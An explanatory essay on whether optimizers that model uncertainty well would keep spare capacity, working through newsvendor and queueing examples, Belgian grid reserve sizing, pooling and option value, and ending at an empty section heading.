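# Would a better-informed optimizer keep buffers for their option value?

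## What is the dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Optimization means choosing the available plan that scores best on a stated measure, such as cost or profit. Suppose a power company owns a standby generating unit that has not run for six years. A buyer offers $2 million for it, and keeping it costs $400,000 a year in maintenance, staff and the interest the company could earn on the sale price. A planner told to cut costs sees six years of upkeep and no output, and may well recommend the sale. If the company sells and a very cold week comes while another plant is out of action, it runs short of electricity.

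Critics of optimization regard the sale as typical of what optimizing does to a system. Their opponents think a planner who recommends it has probably miscalculated.

### The two positions

The engineer Deb Chachra states the critics' claim most bluntly when she writes in *How Infrastructure Works* that "optimizing a system means taking out any slack" (quoted in Working Library's *Against optimization*). She argues that optimization fits a system closely to the conditions its designers expect, which leaves few unused resources when conditions change.

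Klass (2025), in *Against Optimization*, sees "a direct trade-off between optimization and resilience" and compares two accidents. In 2021 the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal, the route for 12 percent of global trade, for six days. Klass argues that a factory that needs its parts within hours of the scheduled time cannot cope with such a delay, while a factory with a week's leeway would hardly be affected. In December 2024 a ship most likely cut the Estlink 2 power cable between Estonia and Finland. No blackout followed, because the Estonian grid had other sources of power.

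Versions of the claim appear in several fields. Kirschenmann applied it to farming in *Why “Optimization” Is Not a Successful Agricultural Strategy* (2014). He drew on Brian Walker and David Salt's book *Resilience Thinking* to argue that when managers hold one part of a system constant, the rest adapts around it and often loses resilience. The computer scientist Vardi points out in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience* (2021) that some hurdles that slow transactions also protect against shocks, so removing them for efficiency removes that protection.

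In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, the physicist Bouchaud (2026) describes how large economic systems may drift, without any outside push, towards the edge of instability, where small disturbances set off large disruptions. In the simplest model, a force of strength κ pulls some quantity back to equilibrium while random noise of size σ knocks it away. The variance is then σ²/2κ, so the swings grow without limit as the pull weakens towards zero. If reserves supply part of that pull, trimming them makes the swings larger. Bouchaud calls his models plausible scenarios and says that no data yet clearly support them.

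Klass's two accidents show that reserves help once a disruption arrives, but not that the reserves were worth what they cost in all the years when nothing happened. The Estonian case also counts partly in favor of optimization, because grid operators use it to schedule their plants. They add a constraint that the network must survive the sudden loss of a large generator or line, so the schedule has to leave enough in reserve. But people wrote that constraint, and the question is whether an optimizer would have kept the reserve without it, simply because keeping it scored best.

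The better-model reply is that fragility comes from poor models of the world, so an optimizer that understood its situation would keep the buffers worth having. Lokad, which sells supply-chain software and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues on its blog that a firm that plans around a single forecast number will run low stocks and nearly full machines, and small surprises will then hurt it. A firm that considers the whole range of possible demand and delivery times, and the cost of each outcome, will pay for slack where it is cheap. On this view, some redundancy is valuable and some is waste, and the "difference lies in option value", meaning what the extra supplier or stock would let the firm do that it otherwise could not, and how often the firm would use it.

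The way people teach optimization gives the reply some support. In one online textbook, several chapters treat every quantity as exact before the chapter *Accounting for Uncertainty* introduces forecast errors in quantities such as customer demand and travel times. The methods work with or without the uncertainty, so a planner who leaves it out has made a modelling choice.

Part of the disagreement is about what "optimizing" means. Klass separates optimizing for "absolute efficiency" from optimizing for goals and optimizing for accuracy, and uses the Suez example to criticize the pursuit of efficiency. If "optimizing" just means removing whatever goes unused in normal conditions, the critics are right by definition. There is a real dispute only if the measure of success can include the cost of running short. The two sides also assume different kinds of knowledge. Chachra says a truly optimized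 system needs near-perfect knowledge. Lokad's planner needs only reasonable odds for next winter's weather, and spare stock has value only because the planner is uncertain.

### The terms

A *buffer* is capacity, stock, time or money held beyond what expected conditions require, such as the extra forty minutes a traveller allows for a drive to the airport that normally takes an hour. *Spare capacity* is a physical buffer, such as a standby unit. Made of Bugs' *Efficiency trades off against resiliency* gives the example of a computer server that runs well below its limit, which looks like waste until a burst of traffic arrives. The essay also warns that idle capacity can simply be waste, and that telling useful spare capacity from waste takes close knowledge of the particular system.

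An *optimizer* is a person, firm, program or AI system that picks the plan that scores best on a stated objective, according to its world model. An optimizer's *objective* is the measure it uses to score plans. The navigation app that chooses the traveller's route is an optimizer, and it may pick different roads from the same map depending on whether its objective is to minimize minutes or tolls. An optimizer's *world model* is its description of what can happen, how likely it is and what each action would lead to. The app's world model consists of the road map and the traffic forecasts. If a bridge closed this morning and the map still shows it open, the app may send the traveller to the bridge, however well it searches for routes.

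*Risk-neutral* means caring only about the average outcome, so that a sure loss of $1 counts the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000. Suppose an airline offers to insure a $1,000 suitcase for $12, and 1 suitcase in 100 goes missing. The average loss is $10, which is less than the price of the insurance, so a risk-neutral traveller declines.

*Option value* is the extra worth of being able to decide later, after learning more, compared with committing now. A refundable ticket has option value for someone whose meeting might be rescheduled. A *precautionary motive* is a reason to hold more in reserve than the average expected outcome would require, because the future is uncertain. A freelancer who earns the same on average as a salaried neighbour may save more because her income varies from month to month.

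### The reply as an argument

For the standby unit, the better-model reply needs four premises:

1. The world model contains the contingency, here a cold week in which another plant fails.
2. The probability and the cost that the model gives to the contingency are about right.
3. The objective counts the loss.
4. The buffer is the best response available.

If all four hold, the company keeps the unit. Suppose the shortage has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost $50 million, and the unit would prevent it. Keeping the unit then saves an average of $1 million a year and costs $400,000 a year. It is worthwhile if the annual probability of a shortage is above 0.8 percent, or once in 125 years.

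Each premise can fail while the others hold. Start with the model. If the planner never considered a plant failure during a cold week, the calculation credits the unit with no benefit at all and the company sells. Lokad concedes this limit: it reserves the word "resilience" for shocks that lie outside what a firm's models, experience and data can reasonably cover. (Whether an optimizer can prepare for such unforeseen contingencies at all is a separate problem.)

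Now suppose the model includes the cold week but puts its probability at 0.5 percent a year. The average saving falls to $250,000, and the company again sells. The six idle years do very little to correct the error, because six quiet years in a row have a probability of about 89 percent if the true chance is 2 percent a year, and about 97 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Practitioners worry about this premise too, though the example here is a novel rather than data. A review from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, discusses *The Decision Factory*, a business novel by Adam DeJans Jr. and John Elam about a logistics company whose elegant models keep failing. The novel argues that the assumptions behind operational plans are almost always out of date by the time anyone carries the plans out.

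The objective can be at fault even when the model is excellent. Suppose the company would lose only $10 million of the $50 million, in sales and penalties, while its customers would bear the rest in cold houses and spoiled food. At a 2 percent chance, the unit then saves the company $200,000 a year, so the company sells it. A better weather forecast would not make the company count its customers' losses. Vardi's account of the Boeing 737 Max suggests a related failure. The aircraft's flight-control algorithm relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the algorithm wrongly registered a stall and put the plane into a dive. A second sensor would have been a buffer. Vardi judges that the engineers put fuel economy and time to market ahead of safety, which would mean the objective was at fault, but underestimating the chance of sensor failure could have led to the same design.

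That leaves the fourth premise. Suppose a large factory agrees to cut its electricity use on request for $150,000 a year, and that this would prevent the same shortage. The company would then be right to sell the unit and sign the contract. The critics would have no cause for complaint, since the protection would remain and cost less.

An outsider sees a company selling an idle generator, whichever premise failed, so an outage after the sale is weak evidence for either side until someone finds out which one it was. The cure proposed in the reply is a better world model, which can repair the first two premises and help an optimizer find the factory contract, but cannot add customers' losses to an objective that leaves them out.

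### Three reasons to hold a buffer

People defend buffers on three grounds, and the better-model reply works better for some than for others. The simplest ground is lower average cost. With a 2 percent chance of a $50 million shortage, the standby unit saves more than it costs over the long run. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average, would keep it even if it expected to learn nothing new.

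Another is the freedom to decide later. Set the cold week aside, and suppose that within a year the company will learn whether a neighbouring plant is going to close. The chances are even. If the plant closes, the standby unit will be worth $4 million to the company. If the plant stays open, the unit will be worth only $500,000 in use, and the company would do better to sell it, for the same $2 million that the buyer offers today. The company can compare three plans:

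- Selling today brings in $2 million.
- Committing today to keep the unit for good is worth $2.25 million on average, less $400,000 for the year's upkeep, which makes $1.85 million.
- Waiting a year and then choosing is worth either $4 million or $2 million, so $3 million on average, less the same upkeep, which makes $2.6 million.

The option value is $600,000, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two commitments. The calculation does not depend on a dislike of risk. A planner who compared only selling now with keeping for good would sell, and this is the kind of mistake the better-model reply is about.

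The remaining reason to keep a buffer is aversion to bad outcomes. If the probability of the cold week really is 0.5 percent, the unit costs $150,000 a year more than it saves on average, and a risk-neutral company sells it. A company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt may keep the unit anyway and treat the $150,000 as an insurance premium. Drivers do much the same when they buy car insurance. As Vardi notes, the business is profitable for insurers, so drivers as a group pay in more than they get back. This reason for a buffer comes from the optimizer's objective, so an optimizer that is not averse to large losses will not acquire it from more information, even perfect knowledge of the odds.

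Aversion to bad outcomes is easy to confuse with a precautionary motive. The freelancer could be saving out of a dislike of risk, but uncertainty might also give a risk-neutral optimizer, which cares only about averages, a reason to hold more in reserve. Whether such an optimizer can have a precautionary motive therefore has to be argued separately.

### AI systems that schedule or run infrastructure

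Energy companies already use AI to optimize supply, generation and transmission, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency estimates that remote sensors and AI-based management could add up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines. Operators commonly set a power line's limit for unfavourable weather, because a wire sheds heat poorly on a hot, still day. On most other days the line could safely carry more, and sensors let operators use that spare capacity. This is a plain gain if the margin covered only ignorance about the state of the line. But if the margin also happened to cover events that the sensors don't measure, the grid has lost some protection without anyone deciding to give it up.

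Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are starting to be used for the same work. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, proposes using them to connect forecasts, grid simulations and the solvers that work out which plants should run. It recommends keeping conventional solvers at the centre of the process, but mistakes can still enter before a solver starts. In one of the tutorial's examples, a voltage limit is misreported, and the solver then optimizes the choice of plants for an incorrect description of the grid.

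In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) worry most about what an AI's model leaves out. They argue that AI in critical infrastructure can handle "statistically representable uncertainty" but struggles with cascading failures and surprises beyond its modelling assumptions. They draw on crisis research, regulation and safety standards, and report no tests of AI systems. They would still allow full automation where people are too slow, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, but would require human approval for decisions such as how to restore service after a failure. A person has time to review the sale of a standby unit. But a program that sets reserves minute by minute makes many smaller choices of the same kind, and a person can check few of them before they take effect.

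## When does minimizing expected cost leave a buffer, and what does better information do to it?

A program that sets reserves minute by minute needs a rule for how much to hold. The simplest rule comes from the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller has to buy the day's newspapers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by night, and running out means losing sales. A power company faces the same choice when it books generating capacity for tomorrow. The solution shows what an optimizer would do if it minimized only average cost and had no instruction to keep a reserve.

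### The newsvendor rule

Let D be tomorrow's demand, which the company does not yet know, and let K be the capacity it books, at a cost of c per unit. Every unit of demand above K costs a penalty of p. The company chooses K to minimize

cK + p E[(D − K)+]

Here (D − K)+ is the shortage, which is D − K if demand exceeds capacity and zero otherwise. E is the average over all the values demand might take.

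Consider one more unit of capacity. It costs c whatever happens. It saves p if demand turns out to exceed K and saves nothing otherwise, so its average saving is p × P(D > K), where P(D > K) is the probability that demand exceeds K. That probability falls as K grows, and the company should stop adding units where the average saving has fallen to the cost:

P(D > K) = c/p

If p is no larger than c, no unit ever pays for itself and the company books nothing.

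If demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, it falls between 90 and 110 on about two days in three. Capacity costs 1 per unit and each unit of shortage costs 20, so the company should accept a shortage on 1/20, or 5 percent, of days. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time, so the best K is about 116.4.

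| Capacity booked | Days with a shortage | Average penalty | Total average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 79.8 | 179.8 |
| 116.4 | 5% | 4.2 | 120.6 |
| 130 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 130.1 |

A planner who books only enough for the average day pays about 50% more than one who keeps a buffer of 16.4 units. The buffer lowers expected cost even if the company is not risk-averse, because a missing unit costs twenty times as much as an idle one.

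The same rule can also make the buffer negative. Suppose each unit of shortage costs only 1.25, as it might for a bakery whose customers will usually take a different loaf. The best probability of a shortage is then 1/1.25, or 80 percent, and K is about 91.6, so the bakery plans to sell out four days in five. This costs 103.5 on average, against 105.0 for baking 100 loaves. If demand is distributed symmetrically around its mean, the buffer is negative whenever a unit of shortage costs less than twice as much as a unit of capacity.

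The power company and the bakery have the same correct model of demand, and the whole difference between 116.4 and 91.6 comes from the penalty. So understanding uncertainty does not by itself make an optimizer keep slack. It makes the optimizer keep the slack that pays at the penalty someone has written into its objective. (Replacing everyday variation with a rare disaster changes the result a good deal, and a later section works through that case.)

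### Spare capacity in queues

In the newsvendor problem, a customer who arrives after the stock runs out gets nothing. Often customers wait instead, which makes the case for spare capacity stronger.

Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 100 samples an hour and can choose how fast an analyser to rent. Each extra sample per hour of speed adds $1 an hour to the rent. Each hour a sample spends in the laboratory costs $4, because a doctor is waiting for the result. The simplest queueing model has one machine, random arrivals and random processing times. In this model, a sample spends an average of 1/(s − a) hours in the laboratory, where a samples arrive per hour and the machine can process s per hour.

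| Speed (samples per hour) | Share of time in use | Average time per sample | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99% | 60 minutes | $501 |
| 105 | 95% | 12 minutes | $185 |
| 110 | 91% | 6 minutes | $150 |
| 120 | 83% | 3 minutes | $140 |
| 140 | 71% | 1.5 minutes | $150 |

The machine with the lowest total cost is idle a sixth of the time. Cutting its speed to 101 to reduce that idle time would save $19 an hour in rent but add $380 an hour in delay costs.

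Delay climbs so steeply near full use because the machine cannot save idle time for later. If it sits idle for ten minutes at nine o'clock, it cannot use those minutes to process the samples that arrive in a rush at 9:30, and a machine with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog.

In general, if speed costs c per unit and waiting costs h per sample per hour, the total cost is cs + ha/(s − a), and the best speed is

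s = a + √(ha/c)

The slack is the square-root term, which is positive however low the cost of waiting is. A queueing system that serves everyone cannot have a negative buffer like the bakery's, because at zero slack the average queue grows without limit. If the laboratory could turn samples away, its buffer could be negative.

Some of the slack would also disappear if the laboratory could make arrivals more regular, which is roughly the purpose of an appointment system. If samples came exactly 36 seconds apart and each took exactly 36 seconds to process, a machine with a speed of 100 samples an hour could run all day with no queue.

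### Sharper forecasts and truer odds

The claim that a "better-informed" optimizer would keep its buffers does not distinguish between several kinds of improvement. The optimizer could have a sharper forecast, which predicts tomorrow's demand more closely, or a more accurate probability distribution, which corrects the odds it was using. It could also know that its model may leave something out altogether. This knowledge supplies no new number for the newsvendor rule, and a later section discusses it.

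Suppose the power company buys a weather service that cuts the standard deviation of its daily forecast from 10 to 5. When the forecast is 100, the company now books 108.2. Its buffer is half as large, and its average cost falls from 120.6 to 110.3. Shortages are still expected on 5 percent of days, but they are half as large on average. With a perfect forecast, the company would book exactly what it needed and keep no buffer.

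On some days, though, the company books more than it used to. Overall, demand varies as much as before, so the daily forecasts must vary, with a standard deviation of √(100 − 25), or about 8.7. When the forecast is 115, the company books 123.2, compared with the 116.4 it used to book every day. If the forecasts are also normally distributed, it books more than 116.4 on about 17 percent of days.

All this assumes that the company can still change its capacity after the forecast arrives. But a company has to decide whether to build or sell a power plant years ahead, before daily weather forecasts exist for the days the plant would run. The standard deviation relevant to that decision is still 10, so better daily forecasts don't change the buffer.

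More accurate odds can also enlarge the buffer. Suppose the power company has assumed a standard deviation of 10 and then learns from a longer record that it is really 20. Its capacity of 116.4 has been leaving it short on about one day in five, at an average cost of 162.7. The correct capacity is 132.9, which doubles the buffer and lowers the average cost to 141.3. Given the same correction, the bakery would cut its baking from 91.6 to 83.2, because more variable demand makes it worthwhile to bake less when a shortage costs hardly anything. If the power company instead learned that it had overestimated the variation, it would trim its buffer.

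| Standard deviation of demand | Best capacity, penalty 20 | Best capacity, penalty 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108.2 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 116.4 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 132.9 | 83.2 |

As the planner's knowledge improves, the buffer first grows and then shrinks. A planner who ignores uncertainty books 100, one who measures it correctly books 116.4, and one who can foresee demand perfectly books 100 again on average. The better-model reply applies to the move from 100 to 116.4. The critics are right that further improvement removes slack, but by then the slack would only be covering mistakes the planner no longer makes.

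The danger is that a planner overestimates the forecast's accuracy. If the company thinks its forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 when the true figure is still 10, it books 108.2 and runs short on about 20 percent of days.

### Asking customers instead of holding stock

A company can often choose how much information to gather. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *Communication and Inventory as Substitutes in Organizing Production*, treat communication and inventory as substitutes for a manufacturing firm, meaning that having more of one reduces the need for the other.

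In a version of the main example, the demand of 100 comes from 100 customers who decide independently, each wanting 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 1. Because their demands are independent, the variances add up, so total demand has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, as before. The firm can phone any customer before it sets its capacity for the day and find out exactly what that customer will need. If it calls 75 of them, only 25 remain uncertain, and the standard deviation falls to √25, or 5.

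At the best capacity, uncertainty costs this firm about 2.06 for each unit of standard deviation, counting both the buffer and the remaining shortages. The total is 20.6 if the firm calls nobody, 10.3 if it calls 75 customers, and zero if it calls all 100. The last 25 calls therefore save as much as the first 75.

Suppose each call costs 0.15. Calling everyone costs 15 and calling nobody costs 20.6, so the firm should call everyone and hold no buffer. Calling 75 customers would cost 11.25 for the calls and 10.3 for the remaining uncertainty, or about 21.6, which is more than either extreme. If the price of a call rises to 0.25, calling everyone costs 25, so the firm should call nobody and hold the full buffer. In this example, a small drop in the price of information can take the firm from a full buffer to none.

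This complicates the better-model reply, because a cost-minimizing firm with an accurate model will hold less stock as communication gets cheaper, so the fall in stocks that critics see across an industry is real. The firm also comes to depend on its telephone lines. If they fail one morning and the firm books the average of 100, its shortage penalty that day averages about 80, compared with about 4 for a firm that kept its buffer of 16.4. A good optimizer would weigh that loss against the daily saving if its model included the possibility of the lines failing.

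### Daily reserves on the Belgian grid

Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage grid, uses forecasts to reset its *balancing reserves* every day. These reserves are capacity that Elia can call on at short notice when generation and consumption don't match. Upward reserves cover a shortage of power and downward reserves cover a surplus.

Until the end of 2019 Elia set its upward requirement once a year. De Vos, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, describe and test the replacement. Three of the six authors worked for Elia, which also paid for the study. Their method has four steps:

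1. Collect the forecasts for the next day, including wind, sunshine, temperature and electricity demand.
2. Find past periods with similar conditions, and use the imbalances that occurred then to estimate how large tomorrow's might be.
3. Add the risk that a power plant or the undersea cable to Britain fails. A few years of records contain too few failures to measure this directly, so the researchers simulate it from the outage probability of each plant.
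4. Set the reserve high enough to cover a target share of the possible imbalances, which in the study was 99.9 percent.

They tried two ways of finding similar periods. Clustering sorts the whole record into groups of similar conditions in advance, while the nearest-neighbour method picks the past moments most like the one ahead. They trained both on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016 and tested them on the following year. The results are simulated, because they first scaled the data up to the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020.

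| Upward reserve (megawatts) | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once a year | 1,417 | 1,417 | 1,417 |
| Set daily, clustering | 1,365 | 1,270 | 1,616 |
| Set daily, nearest neighbours | 1,353 | 1,208 | 1,616 |

Daily sizing cut the average upward reserve by 52 to 64 megawatts, or about 4 percent. But the daily requirement exceeded the old fixed level about 15 percent of the time for upward reserves and 20 percent for downward ones. The upward requirement rose when the forecast was for strong wind, because output can fall further below a high forecast. De Vos and colleagues estimated that these methods save €2.5 million to €3.0 million a year, while the tool costs €0.85 million to €1.1 million a year to develop and run.

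Some of the reduction came from covering fewer periods rather than from better prediction. The fixed reserve covered 99.93 percent of periods, slightly more than the target, while the daily methods covered 99.90 and 99.89 percent. Over a year, that would leave roughly 10 to 14 more quarter-hours uncovered. Clustering did shift protection toward the riskiest fifth of periods, covering 99.89 percent of them, compared with 99.86 percent for the fixed reserve. The nearest-neighbour method held 46 megawatts more than the fixed reserve in its riskiest periods but covered the same share of them, 99.84 percent. Because differences this small depend on a handful of events, the researchers also compared clustering with the fixed reserve at looser targets, where daily sizing had a clearer advantage.

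Forecasts had a limited effect because the largest upward risk hardly changed from day to day. At least one of Belgium's nuclear units, each about 1,000 megawatts, was always scheduled to run, and weather forecasts don't reduce the chance that one trips. In a simulation of 2027 with gas plants in place of the nuclear units, the average saving from daily sizing roughly doubled, to between 98 and 124 megawatts.

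The study also tested a less favourable scenario for 2020, in which electricity traders got no better at balancing their own supply and demand. The yearly method then required 1,564 megawatts and the daily methods 1,436 to 1,471. The daily methods required more in this scenario than the crude yearly method did in the main one, because the greater variation outweighed the better forecasts.

Elia adopted the approach. Under the rules in Elia (2023), it calculates the reserve it needs for each quarter-hour of the next day before 7 a.m., combining the two methods and using two years of past imbalances. The result cannot fall below the largest single failure Elia expects. In October 2024, daily sizing was also due to start for the faster, automatic part of the reserve (Elia, 2024). Britain's operator, NESO, has tried something similar with a prototype that learns reserve needs from past conditions.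 *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports better predictions.

Elia (2022) says these methods are meant to minimize reserve needs as variable renewable generation grows. This is the kind of optimization critics object to, and on this evidence it lowers the average reserve while adding protection on many risky days. Here too, people set the level of protection. European rules require a method that covers at least 99 percent of imbalances and the largest single failure, and the Belgian regulator approves the details. De Vos and colleagues point out that more elaborate models can be used to weigh the cost of reserves against the benefit of reliability, but they need cost data on individual generators that European operators may not have.

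Under the newsvendor rule, accepting a shortage 0.1 percent of the time minimizes average cost only if a unit of shortage costs 1,000 times as much as a unit of reserve. Reserving a megawatt for an hour cost €2.50 to €5.50 in the study, so the implied cost is €2,500 to €5,500 for each megawatt-hour of shortage. The rules from 2023 have a target of 99.0 percent, which accepts a shortage 1 percent of the time and so implies a shortage cost only a tenth as large. If imbalances followed a normal distribution and no minimum applied, the looser target alone would shrink the reserve by about a quarter, far more than the 4 percent that came from daily forecasting.

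The Nordic grid operators faced a similar choice and settled on 99.5 percent in *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026*. They rejected higher values, such as 100 percent, because a few extreme observations would then inflate the reserve. They rejected values of 99 percent or less because these consistently threatened secure operation.

When sizing its reserve, Elia also excludes periods with unusual events, such as a breakdown in the link between national electricity markets, before estimating the risk, on the grounds that two years of data cannot represent them. Elia has separate procedures to find extra capacity for events "not fully accounted in the FRR needs" (FRR is the balancing reserve).

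### Pooling

Sharing reserves is another way to hold less. Suppose four regions each have the power company's demand, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Separately they need four buffers of 16.4, or about 66 in all. If their demands are independent and they share capacity, the variance of the total is 400 and its standard deviation is 20, so a single buffer of 33 gives the same 5 percent chance of a shortage. This halves the total slack without any new information about demand. The regions can share because when one has unusually high demand, the others usually don't. In general, the shared buffer for N equal and independent risks is √N times the buffer for one of them, rather than N times.

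Pooling saves less when demand is correlated across regions. If the correlation between any two regions is 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 and the shared buffer has to be 52, so pooling saves about a fifth instead of half. If the regions always peak together, it saves nothing. An optimizer that wrongly assumed independence in the 0.5 case would hold 33 and run short on about 15 percent of days, even if it knew the distribution of demand in each region perfectly. Correlation is part of the world model, and it can't be estimated from each region's records separately.

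Elia faces this inside Belgium too, because its offshore wind farms stand close together. Elia finds that their output is very highly correlated, especially in storms, so a reserve calculation that treated them as independent would be badly wrong. Elia leaves storm losses out of the calculation because forecasters can predict the largest storms at least a few hours ahead. The companies responsible for balancing the wind farms' output can then arrange cover, and Elia has a fallback if they don't. De Vos and colleagues assume that power plants fail independently, which might not hold in a severe cold spell.

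Elia also pools reserves across borders. In Elia (2020), the operator proposed buying less upward reserve each day because neighbouring operators would contribute more, and in January 2021 it raised the shared amount by 200 megawatts. Suppliers responded by offering less of the slower, manually activated reserve. Elia (2021) reports that the volume offered settled at about 900 megawatts on average, some 200 less than before. Febeliec, which represents industrial electricity users, complained that the healthy margins of mid-2020 had largely disappeared by summer 2021. Elia replied that offers still exceeded its needs by about 200 megawatts on average, and that suppliers who expected to lose an auction had stopped bidding. Some of the missing capacity therefore still existed, but nobody had a contract to keep it ready.

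FEBEG, the federation of Belgian electricity and gas companies, raised a more basic objection in a consultation that Elia (2022) published. It complained that Elia counted on a fixed 250 megawatts from its neighbours all year and assumed that energy would be available 100 percent of the time. FEBEG has an interest in the matter, since companies that sell reserves earn more when Elia buys more in Belgium. But a cold, windless evening can affect several countries at once, and the neighbours may then need their own reserves.

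## Does option value always favour spare capacity?

Option value matters most for choices that are hard to reverse. A company that books reserves each morning can correct a bad choice the next day, but one that scraps a power plant cannot get it back. Option value therefore often favors keeping a buffer. It can also favor not building one, because a company can rarely sell a plant nobody needs for what it cost.

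### Keeping an old unit

Suppose a company can scrap an old generating unit today for $30 million, or pay $5 million to keep it for a year. By then it will know whether the region faces a shortage of capacity. If there is a shortage, which has a probability of 0.2, the unit will be worth $250 million. Otherwise the company can still scrap it for $30 million. In millions of dollars, keeping the unit is worth

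0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 69

on average, more than twice what scrapping it now would bring.

As with the standby unit earlier, even a risk-neutral owner gains from waiting, because it can match its choice to the news. If it had to keep this unit for good, and the unit had no use without a shortage, keeping it would be worth 0.2 × 250 − 5, or 45, so the right to scrap it later adds 24. If the unit were instead certain to be worth 50 in use, which is the same average, the owner would never scrap it and the right to do so would add nothing. In general, if V is the unit's value in use,

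E[max(V, 30)] ≥ max(E[V], 30)

On the left the owner chooses after learning V, and on the right it chooses beforehand.

If the probability of a shortage is only 0.02, the company should take the 30, because keeping the unit is worth only 29.4. A shortage makes the unit worth 220 more than scrap, so the right to decide later is worth 0.02 × 220, or 4.4, but it costs 5. The break-even probability is about 2.3 percent.

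Economists developed this reasoning for environmental decisions. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) traces it to papers from 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. The standard example is a forest, whose owner can postpone felling the trees but can't undo it. The *quasi-option value* is the value of waiting when news will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it won't. For the old unit at a probability of 0.02, waiting with news is worth 29.4. Waiting without news is worth 25, because the company would pay the upkeep and then scrap the unit anyway. The quasi-option value is therefore the same 4.4.

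Quasi-option value is positive whenever the news could change the decision, so an analyst can truthfully report a positive value for almost any idle plant. But the owner must still compare it with the cost of waiting. A different measure, associated with the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the difference in value between the best plan that allows waiting and the best plan that doesn't. It is zero for the old unit at a probability of 0.02, because the best plan is to scrap it today even when waiting is allowed.

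The two measures can also differ when waiting is the right choice. The 2015 paper describes a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth 600. Deciding today to build next year, whatever the price, is worth 545, and waiting to build only if the price rises is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 173, while the quasi-option value is about 227. Someone who uses the quasi-option value has to add it to the 545 from deciding today to build next year to find the full value of waiting.

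### Building a new unit

Now suppose the company doesn't own a unit but can build one for $100 million. The unit will turn out to be worth either $250 million or nothing, with equal chances. Building now nets $25 million on average (125 − 100). Waiting to find out, and building only if the unit is needed, nets $75 million on average (half of 150). Waiting is better because it saves the $100 million in the half of cases where the unit would be worth nothing.

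So a sensible planner may turn down a project whose average benefits exceed its costs, as *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed in an early analysis of irreversible projects. Option value favors postponing steps that are hard to undo, so the same reasoning that kept the company from scrapping the old unit also keeps it from building a new one.

The result for the new unit depends on what the company could do later:

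| Circumstances | Build now | Wait for news |
|---|---|---|
| No resale value, and building later costs 100 | 25 | 75 |
| The company can resell an unneeded unit for 60 | 55 | 75 |
| Building later costs 200 | 25 | 25 |
| Resale for 60, and building later costs 200 | 55 | 25 |
| The company cannot build in time after the news | 25 | 0 |

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, find that the chance to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the chance to sell later raises it. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, add that the value of waiting comes from the ability to expand later, though people often attribute it to irreversibility. Irreversibility removes the chance to sell, which would have encouraged the firm to invest now. In one of their models, the cost of adding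 capacity rises over time, for example because other firms are using up the good sites. The faster it rises, the less the firm gains by waiting. If later expansion is impossible, the firm should invest now whenever average benefits exceed costs.

The option to resell is often worth little for the kind of plant that could serve as a buffer. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steel maker, which will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed and other steel makers don't want to buy one. A generating company would probably have the same trouble selling a unit it didn't need.

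### How uncertainty can shrink capacity

The choice is usually how much to build as well as whether to build. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, Pindyck (1986; journal version 1988) considers a firm whose demand fluctuates randomly. The firm can add capacity instantly at any time but can never sell it.

A unit of capacity can stand idle when demand is low and earn money when demand is high, so more variable demand makes each unit worth more. That seems to be a reason to build a larger plant. But more variable demand also makes it more valuable to wait and see whether demand grows, and Pindyck finds that this second effect is larger. The firm should keep adding units only until

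ΔV = k + ΔF

Here ΔV is the value of one more unit, k is its price, and ΔF is the value of the right to buy that unit later, which the firm gives up by buying it now. In his numerical example, with demand that varies by about 20 percent a year, three planners would choose very different capacities:

| Planner | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Treats future demand as certain | 1.5 |
| Allows for uncertainty but ignores the option to wait | about 2.3 |
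| Allows for uncertainty and the option to wait | 0.67 |

With unlimited capacity, this firm would produce 2 units at today's demand. The planner who ignores the option to wait therefore holds about 0.3 of a unit in reserve, while the one who gets the whole calculation right holds none. Pindyck's measure of demand would have to fall by two-thirds before any of the second planner's capacity stood idle.

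This result counts against the expectation that a planner will hold more slack as it learns to reason properly about uncertainty. It is consistent with the better-model reply, which claims only that a planner with a better model would keep the buffers worth having. But anyone who gives that reply can't then treat a low reserve as a sign of a crude model, because in this example the planner with the crude model is the one that holds the reserve.

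*A Note on Competitive Investment under Uncertainty* (Pindyck, 1991) finds that uncertainty reduces irreversible investment even when competitors can enter freely, so the effect doesn't depend on the firm being a monopoly. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) provides some empirical support, reporting that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was higher. It measured total investment, so it doesn't show how much of the capacity they didn't build would have been spare.

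### Construction time

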